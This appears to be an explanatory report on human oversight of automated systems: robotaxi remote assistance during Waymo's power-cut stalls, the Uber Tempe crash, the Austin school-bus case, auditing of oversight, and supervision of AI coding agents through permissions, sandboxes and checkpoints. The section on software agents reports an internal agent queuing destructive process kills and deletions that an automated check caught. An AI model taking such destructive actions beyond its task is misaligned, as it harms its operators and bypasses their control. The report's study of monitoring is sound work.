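- **6 to 8 p.m.:** The city received more reports of problems with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted the company himself. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes got no effective response.

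The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA thinks these counts are too low because staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports.

According to Waymo's data, 829 of its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo first refused to give such numbers at a regulators' conference in January, claiming they were trade secrets. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since many cars stopped more than once.

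#### What went wrong

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

The 96% figure supports him, since most of the cars could continue once they had waited. So does the hotline, where people rather than cars failed to respond. But the software helped create the shortage by sending the requests, and Waymo's first remedy was to change the software. A rule that suited a small fleet had become unsuitable as the fleet grew.

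Outsiders can't tell how many stops a faster answer would have prevented. In its filing to the regulators, Waymo says it can't always determine whether a stopped car needed the help it received. The length and location of each stop are also confidential.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that another cause may be a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can produce longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers the last of five cars in a line frees none of them, because the first is still in the way.

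Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon. It began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. By the hearing in March, it had also given hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing urgent problems. Its representatives would not give a date for increasing its capacity to respond.

### Why the companies' ratios are not comparable

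Waymo has 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Other figures reported in 2026 are 40 for WeRide and 20 for Pony.ai, two Chinese robotaxi companies. These ratios do not show that Pony.ai's cars need twice as much help as WeRide's.

The number of vehicles may include those that are parked or charging. If a third of Waymo's fleet were off the road, each agent would have 29 active cars instead of 43. The number of agents is just as uncertain. Waymo describes its 70 agents as on duty, but The Voice of San Francisco writes that the company "maintains" about 70, which could mean its entire staff. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes at least 168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time employees. A total staff of 70 would therefore put only about 17 agents at work at a time, each with 180 vehicles. Waymo's description is probably correct,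 but its representatives refused to give the ratio when city supervisors asked for it in March.

The jobs also differ. An agent who confirms a car's plan can finish in seconds, while a remote driver may be occupied for several minutes. Companies may or may not count the people who talk to passengers, answer the emergency hotline or collect stranded cars. A low ratio of cars to staff could mean that the cars need a lot of help, that the company wants to answer quickly, or that it has hired staff for a larger fleet it expects next year.

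A regulator comparing companies would need the number of requests per vehicle-hour, the time per answer, and the share of answers that arrive before the car's deadline. These figures should cover the busiest hours as well as the average, because a centre with a good average can still fail when the city needs it most.

### Comparing the remedies

A simplified example of a power cut shows how much each remedy could help. Suppose the power cut affects 800 of the 3,000 cars in the earlier example, and each of the 800 needs a one-minute confirmation from an agent after every 10 minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars still send one request an hour, which keeps about 37 of the 70 agents busy. The remaining 33 agents can answer 33 requests a minute, but the 800 affected cars would send 80 a minute if they all kept moving.

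The backlog grows quickly but eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when about 470 of the 800 cars are standing still, since the 330 still moving send 33 requests a minute.

| Change | Cars standing still |
|---|---|
| None | About 470 of 800 |
| 20 more agents | About 270 of 800 |
| Half as many requests from the affected cars | About 130 of 800 |
| Half as many cars in the area | About 70 of 400 |
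| Agents take 30 seconds per answer instead of 60 | About 40 of 800 |

These numbers come from invented request rates and do not reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. In this example, adding 20 agents, or 29% more staff, helps much less than halving the number of requests.

#### Spare staff

The company would need about 40 more agents just to keep up with the requests. Staffing 40 extra seats around the clock for a year would take about 350,000 working hours, nearly all of them unnecessary. On-call staff would cost less, but they would have to start quickly, because if all 800 cars start meeting dark signals at the same moment, about 300 will be standing still after ten minutes.

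At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a workforce that Waymo could expand greatly in an emergency. Waymo said it might use partners such as DoorDash, a delivery company, to help with stalled cars. This could clear blocked streets sooner, but it would not handle the cars' requests for guidance. Spare staff are most useful for moderate surges, such as those caused by a concert or a rainy Friday evening, which happen often enough to justify the cost.

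#### Priority rules

When there are too few agents, the company can choose which requests to answer first. Hoque and colleagues, who devised ThriftyDAgger for a single robot, extended it to fleets in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022). Their software gives each robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. One of their scoring rules combines whether a robot has broken a limit, how uncertain it is and how likely it is to fail. In simulations with 100 robots, their method achieved up to 8.8 times as much as the tested alternatives for the same human effort.

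The result suggests that the order of service matters a lot, but the right score for a warehouse robot may be wrong for a car. A robotaxi centre would have to consider the harm a waiting car does to other people. A car that blocks an ambulance should come first, even if its confidence in its plan is very high and it only needs confirmation. The first car in a blocked line might come next, then a car on a tram track, and finally a car that is safely parked. The centre should also delete requests that cars have already resolved, so that agents do not waste time on them.

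Priority rules do not increase the number of answers. In the example, about 470 cars would still be stopped, but fewer of them would be blocking a fire engine.

#### Fewer and shorter requests

Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about the power cut. This works when the requests are unnecessary. The company could check this by measuring how often an agent's answer changed what the car did. If agents changed the plan in 1 confirmation out of 10,000, removing the confirmations would do little harm. If they changed it in 1 out of 50, removing them would prevent traffic jams but increase the risk of crashes.

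A better display or a simpler question could also help agents answer faster. Halving the time per answer has the largest effect in the table because it helps with every request from every car. Pressing agents to hurry would risk careless approvals.

#### Cooperation among vehicles

Cars can also prevent one another from needing help. Hickert and colleagues analyse motorway merges in traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles. A remote supervisor has to take over if both the merging car and a vehicle on the motorway could reach the merge point within a few seconds. Unlike a car at a dark signal, a merging car can't wait, so its request goes unanswered if all the supervisors are busy.

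Automated cars that communicate can share their planned movements, so the merging car doesn't have to allow for everything they might do. They can also slow down to open a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind them. When 30% of the vehicles are automated, the model predicts that a team of supervisors could cover 99.9999% of the merges that need them if the cars cooperate, compared with just over 90% for the same team without cooperation.

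The improvement is large, but it comes from a mathematical model of free-flowing traffic on a single-lane ring road. The model also assumes that cars arrive at the merges independently, so it doesn't test cooperation when arrivals are correlated.

Cooperation might still help in a power cut. If an agent confirms that the signals at a junction are dark, the centre could send that answer to every car approaching the junction. Five cars there would then need one confirmation instead of five, though each would still have to check for cross traffic itself.

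#### A smaller active fleet

Removing cars from the road reduces both the number of requests and the number of cars that can block a street. In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It had not stopped earlier because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

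The city's busiest period for reports came after Waymo suspended its service, which suggests that a suspension takes effect too slowly to be a last resort. Cars on a trip still have to cross dark junctions to finish it, and empty cars have to cross them to reach a depot. A company should therefore suspend service early and in stages. It could stop accepting trips into the affected area when the average wait exceeds 30 seconds, park empty cars at the nearest safe kerb after a minute, and end the remaining trips at safe places if the wait continues to grow.

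These steps should be automatic, because in the example the backlog becomes serious within ten minutes, and managers may spend that long finding out whether the power will soon return. In a false alarm, the company would lose some fares and leave some people waiting for a taxi, but it could return the parked cars to service as soon as the queue was short again.

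## Preparing the supervisor to intervene well

Shorter queues get an answer to the car sooner, but they don't make the answer more accurate. A supervisor who has watched a screen for an hour without incident may mishandle the one case that matters, for reasons psychologists explained long before robotaxi services existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses factories and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate partly because they consider human operators unreliable. Designers can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and automation has removed the easier work that used to prepare people for them.

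Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator raises a process's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched the process for a long time may become inexperienced again, and then finds it hard to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

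Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. In 1983, many supervisors of automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and Bainbridge mentions the worry that later generations would lack this experience. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) describes an operator who lacks it and whose skill never rises above a novice's. Robotaxi companies can still hire people who have driven ordinary cars for years, but that may be harder in a few decades.

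Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the current situation. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote agent often has only seconds to do the same for a car they have never seen.

A supervisor also cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

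### Why a more reliable machine can get worse help

The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore require the most supervisor training. Suppose a machine needs help 100 times a year and its supervisor mishandles 5% of the cases, or five a year. Engineers then improve the machine until it needs help only 10 times a year. The remaining cases are harder and the supervisor gets less practice, so the share mishandled rises to 30%, or three a year.

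Each intervention is now six times as likely to go wrong, but the number of mishandled cases has fallen from five a year to three. Making the machine more reliable would do net harm only if the supervisor's error rate rose more than tenfold. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a poor reason to keep a machine unreliable. But a company that still assumed a 5% error rate would expect one mishandled case every two years, when the actual number would be six.

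Remote agents are busy, but they can still lack practice with rare kinds of requests. In the earlier example with 3,000 cars and 70 agents, each agent answers about 43 requests an hour, or 343 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 10,000 concerns a school bus whose signals the car cannot read, an agent gets such a request about once every 29 shifts.

### Experiments on attention and awareness

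In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps as the session went on. Citing his work, Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice if it fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

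Reliability makes the problem worse. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarises research showing that people detect a machine's failures less well when failures are rare. Researchers call this lack of attention *automation complacency* and have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes.

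*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than it deserves. A supervisor with this bias may accept a suggestion even after looking at evidence that contradicts it, whereas a complacent supervisor may not look at the evidence.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over when automation fails. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, at levels of control ranging from fully manual to fully automatic, and then had to continue without it. Those who had understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Intermediate levels, which kept people involved in the decisions, reduced the loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris attribute most of the loss to people passively receiving information instead of actively working things out.

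*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a machine went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, which are the second and third of the four stages that designers can automate separately.

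These results suggest that a remote assistance agent who approves a car's finished plan may be more likely to miss a mistake than one who has to choose a plan from the same information. Choosing takes longer, so a designer might reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be serious and the car can wait safely.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. A 44-year-old operator sat at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

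| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision, but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
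| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 s later |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to act during the pause, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Later tests and simulations suggested that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

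An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

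The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and calls it a typical effect of complacency. Her vigilance may not have faded in the way Mackworth described, because the show had been streaming since before the car entered a public road. She knew the company banned phones, and her three-week course would normally have included practice with pedestrian dummies. But she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, which probably made it seem safe to look away.

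Uber had removed one protection against such behaviour and made little use of another. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried a second person, who recorded unusual events. Uber gave that job to the operator as well after installing a tablet that made recording easier. The cars also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. She had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

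### The school bus in Austin

In the Uber crash, the person intervened too late. In Austin, Texas, a remote agent answered the car in time but apparently gave the wrong answer. The facts so far come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

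The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no crashes.

The Office of Senator Markey cites the case to challenge the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, had written that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Markey's office also questions whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. Given the agent's location, a slow overseas connection is an unlikely explanation. Waymo accepts a local licence instead of a US one for its staff abroad.

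A better-trained agent might have answered correctly, but the incident also exposes a weakness in the car's design. The car had correctly stopped on its own, then left that safe position because of one word from a person who could see the street only through its cameras.

Human advice cannot explain all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the road-safety regulator, describes an earlier software defect that could make a car stop for a bus and set off again before the signals ended. Waymo had updated all the affected cars before filing the report in December 2025, a month before the incident on East Oltorf Street. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked on 9 November 2026, since most of the violations came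 after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, nobody outside the investigation can tell how many of the violations followed wrong answers from people.

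### When a machine should reject an answer

A human answer is evidence, and like a sensor reading it has an error rate. Suppose a car's software considers it 80% likely that a bus's signals are active. An agent gives the wrong answer in 2% of such cases, whether or not the signals are on. If the agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is:

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%

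The answer has made the risk much lower, but whether the car should go depends on the costs. If waiting another minute costs £1 and passing an active bus does £1,000 of harm on average, the car should wait unless the risk is below 0.1%. A second "No" from an agent whose errors are independent would reduce the risk to about 0.17%, which is still too high.

These figures are invented, but they support a simple rule. The car should immediately accept an answer that makes it more cautious, because waiting unnecessarily beside a bus does little harm. It should accept an answer that makes it less cautious only if its own sensor data or another person confirms it. It can also keep monitoring the bus until the bus pulls in its stop arms or drives away.

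A car can also reject answers too readily, which defeats the purpose of having people correct its mistakes. If the software is 99.9% sure that an advertising sign is a stop signal, the same calculation would lead it to reject a correct answer from the agent. The company should record every rejected answer and have people check later whether the car or the agent was right. Meanwhile, the car can explain the conflict to the agent, who may have missed something that the car's cameras detected.

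### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### A precise question

An agent who receives only live video must work out what information the car needs before answering. A precise question saves that time. Waymo's question was short and precise, but it combined two facts, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off.

A better request would have separate questions about the type of vehicle and its signals, and would include "I can't tell" as an answer. If the agent then replied that the vehicle was not a school bus, but the software had classified it as one with high confidence, the car could identify exactly where they disagreed. The request should also include a few seconds of video, since a single picture can be taken at a moment when a flashing light is off. Bainbridge warns that a display ideal for normal conditions can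 hide an abnormal one, so the agent also needs a way to look at the wider scene.

#### The machine's intention and uncertainty

The tablet in the Uber car displayed the route and the car's movement, but it did not show the operator that the software kept changing its classification of the object ahead. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even under full braking. An alert at 3.8 seconds, when the classification began to alternate, might have been early enough. But an alarm for every change in classification would probably sound so often that operators would stop paying attention to it.

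Showing what the machine plans to do, such as "I will pass the bus in 5 seconds", gives the supervisor something specific to object to. Showing its confidence risks automation bias, because a supervisor who reads "signals off, 95%" before looking at the bus may simply agree. For serious decisions, the software could collect the supervisor's answer first, then compare it with its own estimate.

Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is too large to correct. A car that steers against a slowly failing tyre may seem normal until just before it loses control. The supervisor therefore needs to see when the machine is making unusually large corrections, as well as the results.

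#### Practice on simulated failures

Operators can keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If that is impractical, Bainbridge recommends simulators. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and operators who have only learned to follow procedures will struggle when no procedure fits, so training should also teach general ways of solving problems.

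An agent who meets a confusing school bus once every 29 shifts could practise on a simulated one every five shifts, and so see nearly six times as many simulated buses as real ones. Practice would probably have helped less in the Uber case, because the operator had to be looking at the road to use any skill. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it added training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres and changed how it checked whether operators were watching.

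#### Planted test cases

Supervisors may pay more attention if they expect to find errors. Airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags for this reason. A robotaxi centre could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, including plans with a deliberate mistake. If one request in 100 is a test, an agent who answers 343 requests a shift gets three or four tests.

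Bainbridge warns against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted cases avoid this problem if the software tells the agent, immediately after they answer, that the case was a test. No vehicle should be waiting for the answer, and the centre should stop the tests when its queue grows.

#### Limits on shift length

Uber required operators to take a break after at most 4.5 hours of continuous driving and recommended one every 2.5 hours. Both periods are far longer than the half hour that people can watch effectively when little happens. Someone who only watches should probably change tasks every 20 to 30 minutes. Agents who answer requests all day are less likely to lose attention through inactivity, but they get tired, so a company should check whether their errors increase towards the end of a shift.

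Shorter shifts would not have prevented the crash in Tempe. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Uber later used a camera system that detected when the operator had looked away from the road for several seconds, alerted them at once and sent a report to a supervisor. This system can catch an operator who is looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

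#### A second opinion

Uber also put two people back in each test car. The NTSB thought the second person could help notice hazards and keep the operator mindful of their duties.

Remote centres can ask a second agent for an answer when a decision could kill someone. The second agent adds little protection if the same picture would mislead both, so that agent should see a later clip or another camera's view, but not the first agent's answer.

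This adds little work if few decisions qualify. For example, if 1% of requests need a second answer of the same length, the agents' work grows by 1%. The car must be able to wait safely for both answers, as it could beside the school bus.

### How an auditor can tell whether oversight works

A company can truthfully report that a person supervises every decision even if that person changes nothing. An auditor can look for several signs:

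| Sign | Suggests effective oversight | Suggests nominal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Answer times | Hard cases take longer than easy ones | Agents answer every case equally fast, or before the video clip could have finished |
| Disagreement with the machine | The rate is close to the machine's measured error rate | The rate is near zero, although reviewers keep finding errors |
| Planted errors | Agents catch most of them, including late in a shift | Agents miss many, or nobody plants any |
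| Power to stop the machine | Supervisors have used it without being punished | Nobody has used it, or it needs a manager's permission |
| Records of checks | They include checks that found nothing | They include only violations |

The rate of disagreement sets an upper limit on how many errors supervisors can be catching:

share of errors caught ≤ disagreement rate / machine's error rate

Suppose reviewers find that 2% of a machine's proposals are wrong, but supervisors reject only 0.1% of all proposals. The supervisors are then catching at most 5% of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. Supervisors may also reject good proposals because they distrust the machine, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that oversight is good.

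Planted errors measure detection directly, but an auditor needs many of them for a precise estimate. If an agent catches 27 out of 30, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%. If a whole centre catches 270 out of 300, the range narrows to roughly 86% to 93%. Auditors should choose the planted cases themselves, because a company may pick easy ones.

Uber's records show why an auditor needs the number of checks as well as the number of violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it kept records only of checks that found a violation, and it usually checked after someone had reported a problem, so nobody could work out how many other operators were using their phones.

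## Applying the same steps to software agents

The methods for supervising vehicles and robots also apply to programs that act inside a computer. A *language model* is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write answers, plans and computer code. It becomes an *agent* when developers give it tools for acting, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses roughly this definition. Anthropic develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, so it has unusually good data on how people supervise agents, but it is studying its own product.

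An agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. This is supervisory control in the strict sense, because the user sets the goal and steps in occasionally while the computer adjusts its own actions based on the results.

The loop can run for hours, and approving every step removes most of its value. Suppose an agent works for 30 seconds before each action that needs approval, and the user takes 10 seconds to read and approve it. The fan-out formula gives 30 / 10 + 1 = 4 agents, which leaves the user no time for their own work. By mid-October 2026, over two thirds of researchers at OpenAI, another AI developer, were running at least 4 agents at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских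 задач* (2026). With the same timings, if one person had to approve every action of 16 agents, each agent would be idle more than 80% of the time.

### Permissions, prompts and checkpoints

| Part of the design | Delivery robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint boundary | Stay on the pavement | Permissions and an isolated environment |
| Runtime monitor | Checks each move before the robot makes it | Reviews each command before it runs |
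| Request for help | Message to a supervisor | Permission prompt or question to the user |
| Fallback | Stop by a wall | Stop and wait, or restore a saved version |

*Permissions* are rules about which files, commands and services an agent may use. An *isolated environment*, or sandbox, is a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can reach only what someone has made available. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. Users can instead switch off all permission checks without any work, but they then have no protection.

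A coding agent has a good fallback for most of its work. Programmers usually keep their files under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can undo a bad edit. A *checkpoint* is a saved state that the user can restore in the same way. Neither lets the user take back an email the agent has sent or data it has published.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day takes about 4 that nobody can undo. A person could easily review 4 actions a day if something reliably picks them out of the 500.

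### Where the analogy fails

A car travelling at 10 metres per second cannot hit anything 100 metres away in the next five seconds, whatever its software does. Runtime monitors for vehicles depend on such physical limits, but computer commands have no such limits. The same command can delete a test file or a company's customer records, depending on where it runs and what the agent's account is allowed to do.

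Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to stop processes in about two thousand places at once and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. No braking formula could have given the last safe moment to step in, so engineers have to limit what a command can reach.

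Commands also run quickly. If a deletion takes a tenth of a second, a user watching the screen can only prevent the next one. But an agent can usually wait for approval more safely than a car can, because delaying a command does not leave a vehicle blocking a street or drifting towards a wall. Human attention is therefore the scarce resource, and deadlines matter less than they do on the road.

The third difference is the number of copies. Robotaxis share software too, but a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes and give them all the same document. Suppose a misleading sentence in it has a 7% chance of causing an agent to make a mistake. About 70 copies would go wrong if they fail independently, but all 1,000 could go wrong at once if they share the fault. An automated reviewer built on a related model may also share it, just as two pedestrian detectors trained on the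 same pictures tend to miss the same people.

### How closely people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's February study measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

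The growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that users were partly catching up with what the models could already do. People probably also gave the agent larger tasks as they came to trust it.

As users gain experience, they move from approving actions beforehand (in the loop) to stepping in when they see a problem (on the loop). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

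Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users interrupted for different reasons. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions users stopped in time.

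Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). Only 11% of pauses were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so complex tasks get less supervision even though their mistakes are probably harder to spot.

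The samples leave a lot out:

- They cover one company's models, and the detailed results come from one product that people use mostly for programming.
- For customers' own agents, Anthropic could see single actions but not whole sessions. Agents that take many small steps therefore count for more.
- Claude itself classified the actions. It sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower than 87% and 67%.
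- Some actions may have been simulated, and people may have reviewed others later, outside Anthropic's view.

The default has also changed since the study, when Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. As of 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan start with automated review, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The 20% and 40% figures therefore describe a choice that most users no longer have to make.

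In OpenAI's figures for January to July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### The price of reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how difficult a task an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures on the same tasks. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the *80% time horizon* is the equivalent for 80% success.

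| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours |

The Opus figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads its 80% horizon as 4 hours instead of 3. On either reading, a user who wants the agent to succeed 80% of the time has to give it tasks no more than a quarter as long as those a user who accepts 50% can give it.

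Higher reliability costs far more. A simplified version of the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, b is 1, and the success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of about 10 minutes. If the 80% horizon is 3 hours, the task length for 99% success falls to about 4 minutes. This sensitivity helps explain why METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

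Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that difficulty for the models hardly rises as task length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a smooth curve is a poor guide in that range.

#### What the horizons leave uncertain

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are hard enough. METR (2026) had already noted in January that the newest models could do all but relatively few of the tasks. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, not a precise value.

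The hours also describe how difficult a task is for a person, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. The people METR paid were new to the work, so an expert who knew the project would often need less time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examines the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 3-hour horizon could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7 hours. The rate of improvement is more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried.

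On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, where its success rate is about 50%, about a third succeeded every time and about a third failed every time. A second attempt at a failed task therefore has less than an even chance of success. Running the agent again helps with the remaining third, but someone has to recognise the tasks it always fails.

METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR had them design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

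#### Results on everyday work

Agents do worse on companies' own work than on METR's tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the unaided success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

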